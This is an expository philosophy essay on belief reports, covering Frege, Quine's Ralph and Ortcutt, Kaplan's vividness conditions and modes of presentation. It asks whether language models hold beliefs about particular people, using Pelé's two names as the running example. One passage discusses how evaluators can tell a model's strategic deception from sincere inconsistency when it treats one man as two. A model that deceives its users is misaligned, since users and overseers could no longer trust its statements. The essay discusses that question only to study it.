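# Whether learned systems have beliefs about particular objects, and under which modes of presentation

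## What it means to say that a system believes something about an object

In a belief report, a speaker attributes a belief to someone or something, as in "Galileo believes that the earth moves" or "the model believes that Pelé was a footballer". Philosophers, thinking mostly of human believers, have argued about such reports since the German logician Gottlob Frege posed a puzzle about them in 1892. People now make such reports about learned systems, whose behaviour comes from numbers that an automatic procedure fits to data rather than from rules that a programmer writes. The best known are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

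The report about Pelé includes at least two claims, that the model has a belief and that the belief is about a particular man. A listener may also take it to describe how the model thinks of him. One of these claims can be true while another is false, and for a language model each needs its own evidence.

### Belief, content and reference

The content of a belief is what the believer believes, and it determines the condition under which the belief is true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, someone who believes that *a* is F has a belief about *a*, which is true if and only if *a* is F. For example, the belief that Pelé was a footballer is about Pelé, and it is true if and only if he was a footballer. Other beliefs, such as the belief that whales are mammals or that at least one person is mortal, also have truth conditions but don't single out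 a particular whale or person.

A person can believe something without thinking about it at the time. Some theorists separate standing attitudes, which a person keeps while thinking about something else, from occurrent ones, which are active at the moment, and some allow that certain attitudes never become conscious. We can therefore ask what a machine believes without first settling whether it is conscious. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a critique of arguments against mentality in language models, similarly holds that a system needs less to count as having knowledge, beliefs and desires than to count as having conscious experience, which should be attributed with greater caution.

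Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" are co-referring terms because they refer to the same Brazilian footballer. In most cases, swapping one for the other cannot make a true sentence false. If Pelé played for Santos, then Edson Arantes do Nascimento played for Santos, whether or not anyone knew his full name.

Replacing a name with another name for the same object usually doesn't change whether a sentence is true, but this seems less certain after the word "believes". The standard illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* discusses at length, is Lois Lane, who admires Superman and works beside Clark Kent without realising that they are the same man. She believes that Superman is strong, but most people would deny that she believes that Clark Kent is strong. Frege's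 explanation was that she thinks of him in two ways, under two modes of presentation. Many philosophers also hold that belief reports have a transparent reading, on which swapping the names doesn't affect whether the report is true, and an opaque reading, on which it may.

We find out what Lois believes largely from the sentences she accepts. The philosopher Saul Kripke called the principle behind this practice "disquotation": someone who sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes what it expresses. A converse principle is that someone who sincerely, reflectively and competently refuses to accept a sentence does not believe what it expresses.

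People read beliefs off a language model's answers in much the same way. Suppose a user asks a model what Pelé did for a living, and it answers "footballer". The user then asks what Edson Arantes do Nascimento did for a living, and it answers "actor". By disquotation, the model believes that Pelé was a footballer, and by the converse principle, it does not believe that Edson Arantes do Nascimento was one. But both names refer to the same man, so it is unclear whether the model believes of him that he was a footballer. It is also unclear whether a model can accept a sentence "sincerely" at all. The pair of names comes from *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, in which Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) distinguish storing a fact about a thing from reaching that fact through a given name. They found that changing only the name often turns a right answer into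 a wrong one, or the reverse.

### What a language model is

A language model is an artificial neural network: layers of simple connected units, in which every connection has a numerical weight. These weights are the main part of the model's parameters. As Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain, the network does not work on words directly but on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next:

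P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

A language model predicts the next token in a text. After "To be or not to", a good model gives a high probability to "be". During training, an algorithm runs the network over a body of text, often trillions of words, and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. To write, the system picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The tokens of "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" don't show that the two names belong to one man. A model that connects them does so because of what it learned from text in which people used the names, or because of something in the current conversation.

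The parameters normally stay the same while people use the model, but the activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text, change from one input to the next. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives a simplified account of how parameters and activations work together when a model completes "Michael Jordan plays". At each token the model holds a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and certain directions in the space of such vectors correspond to recognisable features of the input. A mechanism called attention carries the feature for "Michael" forward to the position of "Jordan". Later layers combine the two into a single Michael Jordan feature and use it to retrieve associated information from the parameters, such as that he plays basketball. Attention then moves this information to the last position, where it makes "basketball" the likely next token.

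A system might get from "Pelé played" to "football" by a similar route. That would leave open whether "Edson Arantes do Nascimento played" passes through the same feature, through a second feature with its own store of facts, or through nothing specific to the man. Even in the last case, the system could answer correctly, because "football" is a natural guess when any Brazilian man's name appears with a question about sport.

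Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system cannot believe anything because it is a device for predicting tokens. This inference treats the training objective as a complete account of what the system does, and it leaves out the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The first stage of training produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further on examples of good responses and on human rankings of its replies.

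Even after that, the network is only a component. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, describes a ladder of systems. The bare network, at the bottom, only takes in a sequence and returns probabilities. The next step is a conversational agent, a program that samples words from the network and takes turns with a user. Above that are systems that accept images, fetch web pages or run code, and then systems that control a body. Shanahan thinks the word "belief" needs fewer caveats at each step up, because we normally use it for creatures that change what they do after finding something out. A simple chatbot cannot walk over to a pot and see whether it is full of water. Systems that search the web and run code are now in ordinary use. In the Pelé case, a chat system that can search may look up the unfamiliar name and answer correctly where the bare network would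 have failed.

In the phrase "the model believes", "the model" could refer to several things. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish, among other candidates, the model as a mathematical function, the hardware that runs it, the model as it runs in a single conversation, and the persona it adopts. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours entities tied to the memory thread of a conversation, and credits them with "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether they are beliefs in the full sense. Which candidate we choose can affect whether we attribute a particular belief. If a user mentions early in a chat that Pelé's full name was Edson Arantes do Nascimento, the system may connect the two names for the rest of that conversation, without any change to its parameters or to other conversations.

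### Four questions in one

The question whether a system believes something about an object divides into four:

1. Does the system have states that are beliefs?
2. Is any of those states about one particular object?
3. Does the system think of that object in some particular way?
4. Do facts about the system fix what that way is, or does the person who reports the belief supply it?

A model might complete "Pelé was a Brazilian" with "footballer" because the phrase is common, but fail when the question is reworded or asks for a consequence. Few people would call this habit a belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn this idea into a test. They give a model 16 differently framed requests about each of many cases, such as whether a given patient has kidney disease. They then check whether a single number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, lets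 an observer predict some of the responses from the others. For highly capable models, it does. But the requests vary the task while keeping the description of the case the same. A good score therefore supports the claim that the model has beliefs, but doesn't show how it would respond if the same patient were referred to by another name.

A system could have a belief that Pelé makes true without having any beliefs about him. Suppose that what a model has stored amounts to the belief that whoever scored the most goals for Santos was a footballer. Pelé makes this belief true, but if somebody else had scored more, that person would have made it true instead. Its content is general, like that of the belief that at least one person is mortal. A belief about Pelé himself would need some tie to him in particular, perhaps through the history of the texts in which people wrote about him.

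Even if the tie between a system and Pelé exists, it might make no difference *how* the system thinks of him. Suppose the system works like a library catalogue, with one numbered record per person. It uses a name only to find the record number, then discards the name. Pelé's record contains "footballer", so the system gives the same answer whether it is asked about Pelé or Edson Arantes do Nascimento. The record is about him, but nothing in the system corresponds to thinking of him under one name rather than the other. A follower of Frege would object that the record number is itself a way of thinking of him. That may be right, and theories of belief disagree about whether any belief can exist without such a way of thinking. But even if the number is a way of thinking of him, the system's answers don't reveal it.

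Most actual models are less tidy than a catalogue. Suppose a model answers questions about Pelé correctly when they call him "Pelé", "O Rei" (his Brazilian nickname, "the King") or "Santos's most famous number 10", but goes wrong when they use his full name. It evidently thinks of him in some way that the full name does not call up. One observer reports that it thinks of him as Pelé, another that it thinks of him as the great Santos forward, and there may be nothing in the model's answers or activations that favours either report. If so, the facts about the model rule out saying that it thinks of him under his full name, but leave the choice among the other descriptions to the speaker, and the model has no determinate mode of presentation of Pelé.

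Answering yes to all four questions would take more definite evidence. Researchers might find one feature that responds to "Pelé" and another that responds to his full name, each tied to separate information, so that altering one changes only the answers to questions that use its name. If these states are beliefs about the man, the model would be treating one man as two, as Lois Lane does.

### Why the answers matter

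According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Many of them have to decide what else to expect from a system based on an answer it has just given. Smolin and Wilder point out that beliefs, if models have them, would help users understand a model's decisions and give developers something to train besides outputs.

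Suppose an archivist asks a chat system to collect every document about Pelé. The press cuttings call him Pelé, but the contracts and tax records use only his full name. The system has just answered a dozen questions about Pelé correctly. If it applies its information to the man under either name, the archivist can expect it to find the contracts. If it treats the two names as belonging to different people, it will miss them, and the archivist could not have predicted this from its answers about "Pelé". If it has only learned to respond to certain phrases, it may miss some of the cuttings too, since some will use unfamiliar wording.

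The same distinctions matter for judging whether a model is honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that telling strategic deception apart from simpler behaviour requires claims about what a model believes and what it is trying to do. Suppose a model calls Pelé a footballer and later denies that Edson Arantes do Nascimento was one. These are claims about the same man, and they cannot both be true. An evaluator who considers only whom the claims are about, and not the names used for him, may suspect a lie. But a model that treats him as two people could give both answers sincerely, as Lois does when she praises Superman and calls Clark Kent weak.

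A model's statements about itself are even harder to interpret. Suppose a user asks a model whether it knows who Edson Arantes do Nascimento was, and it replies, "I don't know who that is," though it can recite the career of Pelé, who is the same man. Whether the reply is false depends on whether knowing who someone was requires only having information about him or also being able to retrieve it from the name in the question. It also depends on what "I" refers to. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) lists the model, the service, the character and the session as candidates, and requires anyone who infers a mental state from a report to specify whose state it is. If the user gave both names for him earlier in the same chat, the conversation may link the names in a way the network alone does not, so the reply could be true of the network but false of the system the user is talking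 to.

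## The transparent and opaque readings of a belief report

*Quantifying In* (Kaplan 1968) takes an example from Bertrand Russell in which a guest on a yacht tells the owner, "I thought that your yacht was longer than it is." The guest means that he believed the yacht was longer than a certain length, which is in fact its actual length. He doesn't mean that he believed the yacht was longer than itself. The words "it is" pick out the actual length as the guest knows it now, and don't describe how he thought of it before. Listeners understand such reports easily, but philosophers have found it hard to explain how they differ from reports that do convey the believer's way of thinking.

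### Ralph, the man in the brown hat and Ortcutt

Much of the later discussion goes back to the American philosopher W. V. Quine. In *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (Quine, 1956), he observes that "Ralph believes that someone is a spy" can mean either of two things:

- Ralph believes that ∃x (x is a spy). In words: Ralph believes that there is an x such that x is a spy.
- ∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy). In words: there is an x such that Ralph believes x to be a spy.

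The quantifier ∃x means "there is an x such that". On the reading Quine calls notional, it stands inside the belief, and Ralph merely thinks that spies exist. On the reading he calls relational, it stands outside, and there is somebody whom Ralph suspects of being a spy. Quine thinks the difference is vast, because most of us believe that there are spies but suspect nobody in particular. *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (Crawford 2008), a defence of Quine that reuses his title, points out that a speaker can force the notional reading by adding "but no one in particular".

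In Quine's next example, Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat in questionable circumstances, and he suspects that the man is a spy. Ralph also knows vaguely of Bernard J. Ortcutt, a grey-haired, respected member of the community whom he remembers seeing only once, at the beach. He would sincerely say that Ortcutt is not a spy. Ralph doesn't realise that the man in the brown hat is Ortcutt.

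To test whether a term does nothing except pick out an object, we replace it with a co-referring term and see whether a true sentence can become false. "Ralph glimpsed the man in the brown hat" passes this substitution test. If it is true, then Ralph glimpsed the man at the beach, because they are the same man. Now put the same description into a belief report:

1. Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy.
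2. The man in the brown hat is the man at the beach.
3. Therefore, Ralph believes that the man at the beach is a spy.

The premises are true, but on the most natural reading the conclusion is false, since Ralph thinks the man at the beach is perfectly respectable. The description "the man in the brown hat" was therefore doing more than picking out Ortcutt. It also conveyed how Ralph thinks of him, which makes the reading opaque. (The notional sentence "Ralph believes that there is an x such that x is a spy" has no term for a particular person, so the test has nothing to replace until we supply one.)

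To test the relational form, we put the description outside the belief:

1. The man in the brown hat is such that Ralph believes him to be a spy.
2. The man in the brown hat is the man at the beach.
3. Therefore, the man at the beach is such that Ralph believes him to be a spy.

This conclusion is true if the first premise is, although it may sound odd. The opening words only pick out a man, and "him" refers to that man however we picked him out. This is the transparent reading, on which Ralph does suspect the man at the beach, although he would not put it that way.

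### Why Quine objected to "quantifying in"

The obvious way to write the relational form is "∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy)", with the quantifier outside the belief and its variable inside. Philosophers call this "quantifying in". Quine thought quantifying in made no sense when the belief context was opaque.

A sentence such as "there is an x such that x is bald" is true if some object meets the condition "x is bald". Whether Ortcutt meets this condition doesn't depend on how he is described. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* reconstructs the argument, he meets the condition "Ralph believes that x is a spy" under one description and not under another. The variable x supplies no description, so there is no answer to whether Ortcutt himself, apart from any description, meets the condition.

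Kaplan, admitting some exaggeration, compares a name in a belief report, on this view, to the letters "nine" in "Canines are larger than felines". The letters spell the name of a number, but the sentence isn't about a number, so nobody would replace them with "the square of three" or infer that there is some number x such that ca-x-s are larger than felines. If a name after "believes that" worked the same way, we could not expect to replace it with another name for the same thing or quantify into its position.

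One way to resist Quine's argument is to reject the premise that sincere denial rules out belief, which resembles the converse principle of disquotation. Crawford notes that the argument depends on this premise and that Quine gives no reason for it. Without it, we could hold that Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy even though he denies it in those words. Naive Russellians hold this view because they think a name contributes only its bearer to what a person believes. For them, Ralph's suspicion of the man in the hat already is a belief that Ortcutt is a spy. Whether Ralph believes this of Ortcutt then no longer depends on how we name Ortcutt, so quantifying in is harmless. The drawback is that Lois Lane must then believe that Clark Kent is strong.

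Crawford also doubts that the failure of substitution shows that the report relates Ralph to no man at all. We could use a description to identify the person Ralph's belief is about and also to specify how Ralph thinks of him. We then couldn't freely replace it with another description of him, but the report would still be about Ortcutt.

### Belief as a relation among three things

Quine didn't want to give up sentences like "there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy", which he considered indispensable. He briefly tries out two senses of "believes", one opaque and one transparent, and drops the idea; Stephen Stich later denied that the word is ambiguous in this way. Quine's preferred solution keeps a single verb but lets it relate different numbers of things:

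Believes (Ralph, that Ortcutt is a spy)

Believes (Ralph, being a spy, Ortcutt)

The two-place form relates Ralph to a proposition, which is what a that-clause stands for. The three-place form relates him to a property and a man, and we can read it as "Ralph believes being a spy of Ortcutt". It is awkward English, but it moves Ortcutt's name out of the opaque part of the sentence. We can now replace "Ortcutt" with "the man at the beach" and keep the truth of the report. We can also write "∃x Believes (Ralph, being a spy, x)", in which the variable stands outside the opaque part too. In the story, the reports come out as follows:

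| Report | Quine's verdict |
|---|---|
| Ralph believes that there are spies | True |
| Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy | True |
| Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy | False |
| ∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy) | Nonsense |
| ∃x (Ralph believes being a spy of x) | True |
| Ralph believes being a spy of Ortcutt | True |
| Ralph believes not being a spy of Ortcutt | True |

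Quine denies that the last two verdicts make Ralph irrational. Ralph would contradict himself if he believed *being both a spy and not a spy* of Ortcutt, but Quine advises against inferring that combined belief from the two separate ones. Ralph has never put the two beliefs together, because he doesn't know that they concern the same man.

Quine disliked propositions and properties, which he called "creatures of darkness", and suggested using sentences instead. Ralph would then stand in a relation to the sentence "Ortcutt is a spy". Quine adds that the believer need not speak the language of the sentence, or any language. He thinks that describing a mouse's fear of a cat with an English sentence is unnatural but not wrong, like calling a prehistoric ocean current clockwise. If so, the person making a belief report chooses its words, and we can't assume that they match anything in the believer.

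### Three meanings of "de re"

Philosophers often contrast *de re* ("about the thing") with *de dicto* ("about what is said"), but they use these words for different distinctions, one of which is grammatical. A report is grammatically de re if a pronoun or variable inside the that-clause takes its reference from something outside it, as in "Bill is such that Sally believes that he is happy". "Sally believes that Bill is happy" is grammatically de dicto.

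Other philosophers call a report de re if it is transparent, meaning that it passes the substitution test. Reports that are de re in the grammatical sense normally pass, but some others may too. According to naive Russellians, "Sally believes that Bill is happy" stays true when we replace "Bill" with another of his names, even though the report is not de re in the grammatical sense.

Finally, "de re" can describe a belief instead of a sentence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sally concludes on general grounds that exactly one person is at Disneyland, and that whoever is there is happy. Bill is that person, so he makes her belief true, but she has never come across him. Brenda has been spying on Bill from her hotel room and has seen how delighted he is. We can say of either woman that she believes the person at Disneyland is happy. But only Brenda's belief seems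 to be about Bill in particular, so only hers is a de re belief.

Crawford complains that many of Quine's readers conflate these distinctions. He argues that Quine's notional and relational readings correspond to two kinds of mental state, whereas the two-place and three-place forms are two ways of writing reports. For example, "Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy" has the two-place form and an opaque reading, but it describes a belief about a man Ralph has seen.

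### Exportation and the shortest spy

Exportation is the step from an opaque report to a transparent one, in which we move a term from inside the belief to outside it. For example, we might go from "Ralph believes that the man at the beach is not a spy" to "Ralph believes not being a spy of the man at the beach". In 1956 Quine took this kind of step to be valid in general. Kaplan's best-known objection uses a Ralph who suspects nobody, but who thinks that there are finitely many spies and that no two have exactly the same height. Cohen (2008), in notes on Kaplan's paper, sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

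1. Ralph believes that there are spies.
2. So, given what he thinks about their heights, Ralph believes that the shortest spy is a spy.
3. By exportation, Ralph believes being a spy of the shortest spy.
4. So there is someone of whom Ralph believes being a spy.

The argument moves from a belief that nearly everyone has to the conclusion that Ralph suspects a particular person of being a spy. As Kaplan remarks, step 1 would not interest the FBI, but step 4 should. Exportation has erased the difference between the notional and relational readings that Quine set out to protect. The step from 2 to 3 is faulty, because Ralph can be sure that the shortest spy is a spy without having any idea who that is, just as Sally has no idea who is at Disneyland.

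Burdick (1991) reports in *A notorious affair called exportation* that Quine himself later gave up the rule, after Jaakko Hintikka and Robert Sleigh pressed a similar argument. Some philosophers have kept the rule and accept that if Ortcutt is the shortest spy, then Ralph believes him to be a spy, whether or not Ralph could pick him out. This view makes exportation simple, but it doesn't explain why Sally and Brenda seem to be in such different positions.

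Other philosophers allow exportation only under certain conditions. Hintikka required the believer to know who or what the object is. Neo-Russellians, who think that the contents of some beliefs include the object itself, allow exportation for terms that refer directly to their objects. They would count a name like "Bill" as one of these terms, but not a description like "the person at Disneyland".

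### Kaplan's conditions

Kaplan's solution was to define the three-place form by means of the two-place form. His first attempt, in the spirit of Frege, was that Ralph believes being a spy of Ortcutt if and only if:

∃α (α denotes Ortcutt, and Ralph believes "α is a spy")

The letter α stands for a name or description. This makes exportation valid automatically, as Cohen explains, because it is close to a truth of logic that "the shortest spy" denotes the shortest spy. Kaplan therefore replaced "denotes" with a stronger relation, R:

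∃α (R(α, Ortcutt, Ralph), and Ralph believes "α is a spy")

For R to hold, α must denote Ortcutt, it must be a name *of* Ortcutt for Ralph, and it must be sufficiently vivid. The second condition concerns where the name came from. Kaplan compares names with pictures. A photograph is of the person who stood in front of the camera, even if it looks just as much like that person's twin. Likewise, Ralph's "man in the brown hat" is of Ortcutt because Ralph got it from seeing Ortcutt. Causal theories of what a thought is about develop the same idea. Vividness concerns the name's role in Ralph's thinking, wherever the name came from. The name can include images and scraps of description as well as words.

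"The shortest spy" denotes Ortcutt if he is the shortest spy, but Ralph didn't get the phrase through any contact with him, and it gives Ralph almost no information about him. Either of the added conditions can fail while the other holds. If Ralph invents a spy in great detail and Ortcutt happens to fit the invention perfectly, Ralph's name for the imaginary spy is vivid, but it isn't of Ortcutt. Or Ralph might once have brushed against Ortcutt in a crowd and remember only that somebody was there, in which case his "somebody" is of Ortcutt but hardly vivid.

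It isn't obvious how vivid a name has to be, or why one threshold should serve every purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a deeper difficulty. Kaplan wanted to explain beliefs about particular objects in Frege's way, through the believer's ways of thinking of those objects. But his conditions seem to bring in a direct relation between the mind and the object, which is what Frege's opponents had wanted. Kaplan later abandoned the Fregean approach.

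His formula helps with what Crawford calls the problem of "suspended judgement with continued belief". Suppose Ralph hears an unsettling rumour about the man at the beach and no longer knows what to think of him, but is still certain that the man in the brown hat is a spy. We might want to report, of Ortcutt, that Ralph has suspended judgement about whether he is a spy. In Quine's notation, part of this report would be that Ralph does not believe being a spy of Ortcutt. But Ralph does believe this of Ortcutt, because Ortcutt is the man in the brown hat, so we would contradict ourselves.

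Kaplan's version gives us two places to put the word "not":

- There is no α such that R(α, Ortcutt, Ralph) and Ralph believes "α is a spy".
- There is an α such that R(α, Ortcutt, Ralph) and Ralph does not believe "α is a spy".

The sentence beginning "there is no α" is false, because "the man in the brown hat" is such an α. The sentence beginning "there is an α" is true if "the man at the beach" is vivid enough, and it can be true while Ralph still suspects the man in the hat. Crawford thinks Quine can reply by appealing to his assumption about how sincere speech and belief are connected. Still, Kaplan can describe Ralph's doubt only by bringing Ralph's ways of naming Ortcutt back into the report.

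### How speakers judge the two readings

These arguments rely on philosophers' own sense of which reports are true. Zhang and Davidson (2024), in *Interpreting referential noun phrases in belief reports*, asked English speakers in the United States which reports they considered true. In one of their stories, Julie is judging a poetry competition and thinks a certain poem about the ocean will win. She has heard that Nicole, a famous poet, entered a poem about the ocean, so she concludes that Nicole wrote this one. Elizabeth, a less well-known poet, actually wrote it.

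Participants rated reports of Julie's belief on a five-point scale from "highly disagree" to "highly agree". Some saw "Julie believes that Nicole's poem will win the competition", which describes the poem as Julie would. Others saw the same sentence with "Elizabeth's poem", which is true only on the transparent reading. The first experiment used four stories of this kind, and each person saw two reports of each type. The 51 people whose answers the researchers analysed overwhelmingly agreed with reports in the believer's own terms. For the transparent reports, "highly agree" was still the most common answer, but about a quarter of the answers were "highly disagree". Fifteen people highly agreed with both transparent reports they saw, and five highly disagreed with both.

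The second experiment, with 60 people in the analysis, counts against one possible explanation, that many people dislike transparent reports. In its version of the story, Julie reads an excellent anonymous poem and has no idea who wrote it. More than half of the ratings for the "Elizabeth's poem" report were now "highly agree". The researchers found no clear difference between these ratings and those for an opaque case, in which Julie hasn't identified Elizabeth's poem but is sure that it will win, whichever it is.

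The third experiment used the same transparent report for cases where Julie didn't know who the author was and cases where she had the wrong author in mind. Only one of 54 participants highly disagreed with both of the reports they saw when she didn't know, compared with nine when she was mistaken. Zhang and Davidson tentatively suggest that the believer's mistaken description competes with the speaker's correct one, because a reader who has just seen "Julie believes that" expects the words to fit Julie's view. The effect also varied between stories. In the third experiment, only one story showed a clear difference by itself, and another showed almost none.

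Ralph's case may be even harder, because he would deny that Ortcutt is a spy, while the story about Julie doesn't mention any opinion of hers about Elizabeth's chances. The experiments also tested only reports with a that-clause. People might have been more willing to accept "Elizabeth's poem is such that Julie believes that it will win", which is clumsy but harder to misread.

### Reports that follow from what someone believes

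Kaplan assumed that a transparent report needs a suitable connection between the believer and the object. Tancredi and Sharvit (2022), in *Belief or consequences*, reject this assumption. On their analysis, the clause after "believes" never has to state one of the subject's beliefs, but only has to follow from one. Somebody who assesses a report of Ralph's belief supposes, for the sake of argument, that the belief is true, adds some of their own beliefs, and sees whether the reported clause follows. In their version of Quine's story, Ralph sees Ortcutt in a dark alley:

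1. The man in the alley is a spy. (Ralph's belief, which the assessor accepts only hypothetically.)
2. Whatever is true of the man in the alley is true of Ortcutt. (The assessor's own belief.)
3. Therefore, Ortcutt is a spy.

Ralph believes the man in the alley is a spy, and the man is in fact Ortcutt. On the transparent reading, this makes it true that Ralph believes Ortcutt is a spy. The inference must depend on Ralph's belief, or we could credit him with anything we believe ourselves. On the opaque reading, "Ortcutt" stands for whoever Ralph takes Ortcutt to be. The report is then false, because the conclusion has to follow with the name understood in Ralph's way, and Ralph doesn't identify that person with the man in the alley.

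Their analysis also covers cases where the believer has never heard of the object. Pete, an expert on teaching tennis, believes that every six-year-old can learn to play in ten lessons. He doesn't know that a six-year-old called Ann exists. Her aunt, hoping to persuade Ann's father to pay for lessons, tells him, "Pete believes Ann can learn to play tennis in ten lessons." Tancredi and Sharvit count this report as true because it follows from Pete's general belief and the aunt's knowledge of Ann's age. Pete has no vivid name for Ann and no de re belief about her. On this view, a transparent report can be true even if the believer has no belief about the particular object.

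They still want to block the report about the shortest spy. They argue that Ralph's phrase doesn't pick out a specific person for him, so an assessor can't reasonably identify "the shortest spy", as Ralph uses it, with Ortcutt. But this argument seems fragile. If we describe Ralph's belief as the generalisation that anyone who is the shortest spy is a spy, an assessor who knows that Ortcutt is the shortest spy could apparently reason as Ann's aunt did and arrive at the report that Kaplan's example was meant to rule out.

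The analysis also needs limits on which premises the assessor can add. Suppose Mary, who has no concept of a real number, writes on a test that 2 + 2 = 1 + 4. An assessor may believe that if Mary's equation holds by her own lights, then some advanced theorem about real numbers is true. The theorem follows from Mary's belief and this conditional, but Mary doesn't believe the theorem. Tancredi and Sharvit therefore let the assessor add only premises of the form "whatever has one property has another". They admit they can't yet explain why inference should be limited this way.

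### A transparent report about a language model

Suppose a model reliably answers "footballer" when people ask about "Pelé", and that this is enough for it to have a belief. An observer reports, "The model believes Edson Arantes do Nascimento to have been a footballer." On the transparent reading, the report is true.

A listener can't tell from the report what the model would answer if the question used the full name. If the model then answered that he was an actor and never a footballer, the observer could add, just as truly, that the model believes him not to have been a footballer. If it answered that it had no idea, it would be suspending judgement about whether he was a footballer while still believing that he was. To describe that case, the observer would need to mention the names.

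On Tancredi and Sharvit's analysis, the listener can't conclude that the model has a belief about Pelé in particular. The report could be true of a model whose only relevant belief is that everyone in Brazil's 1958 World Cup squad was a footballer, as long as the observer knows that Pelé was in the squad. Kaplan would reject the report in that case, because the model would have no vivid name of Pelé. If people interpret reports about models as they interpreted the reports about Julie, some listeners who know that the model takes Nascimento for an actor will reject even the original report, because they will assume that the full name is how the model thinks of him. The observer could prevent this by adding that the model was answering a question about "Pelé".

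## What a mode of presentation is and when it is determinate

Venus is sometimes visible after sunset and sometimes before dawn. The ancient Greeks named the evening star Hesperus and the morning star Phosphorus before they knew that the two were the same planet. Frege observed in 1892 that "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial, whereas "Hesperus is Phosphorus" states something that people had to discover. If a name in a sentence only stood for its bearer, both sentences would say only that Venus is itself.

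Sakai, in *Between Coreference and Synonymy*, explains why Frege rejected the idea that the informative sentence is about words and tells us that two names have one bearer. That idea would turn a discovery about a planet into one about vocabulary. Frege concluded that a name has a sense as well as a reference, and that the sense contains a mode of presentation of the object.

### Frege's constraint

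His argument yields a way of telling modes apart, which philosophers call Frege's constraint:

If a rational thinker can believe that *a* is F while doubting that *b* is F, they think of *a* and *b* in different ways.

On Stephen Schiffer's version, a minimally rational person who believes an object to be F and also believes it not to be F must have two modes of presentation of the object, one for each belief. Quine's Ralph is such a person, since he takes the man in the brown hat for a spy and the man at the beach for an honest citizen, though they are the same man.

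François Recanati distinguishes two versions of the constraint. The modal version requires only that a rational thinker *could* have the doubt, while the non-modal version requires that the thinker actually have it. Someone who has never wondered whether Hesperus is Phosphorus therefore has two modes of presentation by the modal test, but the non-modal test doesn't settle how many they have.

The constraint applies only to rational thinkers, because a careless one might accept and reject the very same thought. It also leaves open what a mode is. To compare the rival answers, take the Babylonian king Hammurabi, who has seen both stars and has no idea that they are one, and consider two reports:

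- Hammurabi believes that Hesperus is visible in the evening.
- Hammurabi believes that Phosphorus is visible in the evening.

Most people would call the Hesperus report true and the Phosphorus report false.

### Frege's senses

According to Frege, the sense of a sentence is a thought, and its reference is a truth value, true or false. He also held that the reference of a complex expression depends only on the references of its parts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* explains that this creates a problem for belief reports. "Hesperus is visible in the evening" and "Phosphorus is visible in the evening" have the same truth value. If they contributed only that value to the reports about Hammurabi's beliefs, the reports would be either both true or both false. Frege's solution was that words after "believes" refer to their usual senses instead of their usual references.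 The two reports then relate Hammurabi to different thoughts, and he can believe one without the other.

The philosopher Donald Davidson found it incredible that familiar words should change their reference inside a belief report. In "Galileo believed that the Earth moves, and it does", the word "it" plainly stands for the Earth, and it seems to get that reference from the earlier words "the Earth". Yet on Frege's theory those earlier words stand for a sense rather than the planet.

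It is also hard to say what the sense of a name is. The sense of "Hesperus" might be "the bright star in the evening sky", but Kripke (1979), in *A Puzzle About Belief*, argues that for most names, speakers have no description that picks out a single bearer. Many people can say of Richard Feynman only that he was a leading physicist, and they would say the same of Murray Gell-Mann. If that description were the sense, the two names would have the same sense for them. But they can still wonder whether Feynman and Gell-Mann are two physicists or one. Someone who knows Cicero and Tully only as "a famous Roman orator" can also wonder whether they are the same man, which they are. By Frege's constraint, such people have two modes of presentation, although they associate the same description with both names.

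David Chalmers has proposed a sense that avoids this problem. Roughly, the sense of "Cicero" for a speaker is "whoever the people I got this name from refer to by it". This can differ from the corresponding sense of "Tully" even if the speaker knows nothing else about either name. But if a speaker can already refer to Cicero because a chain of people passed the name on to them, it is not obvious what a description of that chain adds.

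### Whether senses rescue the logic of identity

Under classical logic's rule of substitution, if *a* is *b*, then whatever we can truly say using a name for *a*, we can truly say using a name for *b*. Reports like those about Hammurabi seem to break the rule. Kaplan thought Frege had saved it by showing that the apparent counterexamples equivocate. Similarly, nobody revises logic because "If Jane has tenure, then Jane has tenure" can express a falsehood when the speaker means two different Janes.

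Goodman and Lederman (2019), in *Sense, reference and substitution*, argue that the rescue fails. Adapted to the case above, their argument is:

1. If Hesperus is Phosphorus and Hammurabi knew that Hesperus is visible in the evening, then Hammurabi knew that Phosphorus is visible in the evening.
2. If Kripke knows that Hesperus is Phosphorus, then Hesperus is Phosphorus.
3. Therefore, if Kripke knows that Hesperus is Phosphorus and Hammurabi knew that Hesperus is visible in the evening, then Hammurabi knew that Phosphorus is visible in the evening.

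Line 1 is an instance of the substitution rule. Line 2 holds because nobody can know something false. Line 3 follows from them by elementary logic, but a Fregean must regard it as false, because Kripke knew of the identity, while Hammurabi knew that Hesperus is visible in the evening but not that Phosphorus is. This time the argument does not equivocate, since every name for Venus in line 3 comes after "knows" or "knew" and so, on Frege's theory, refers to its sense. A Fregean who accepts line 2 must therefore reject line 1 and the substitution rule.

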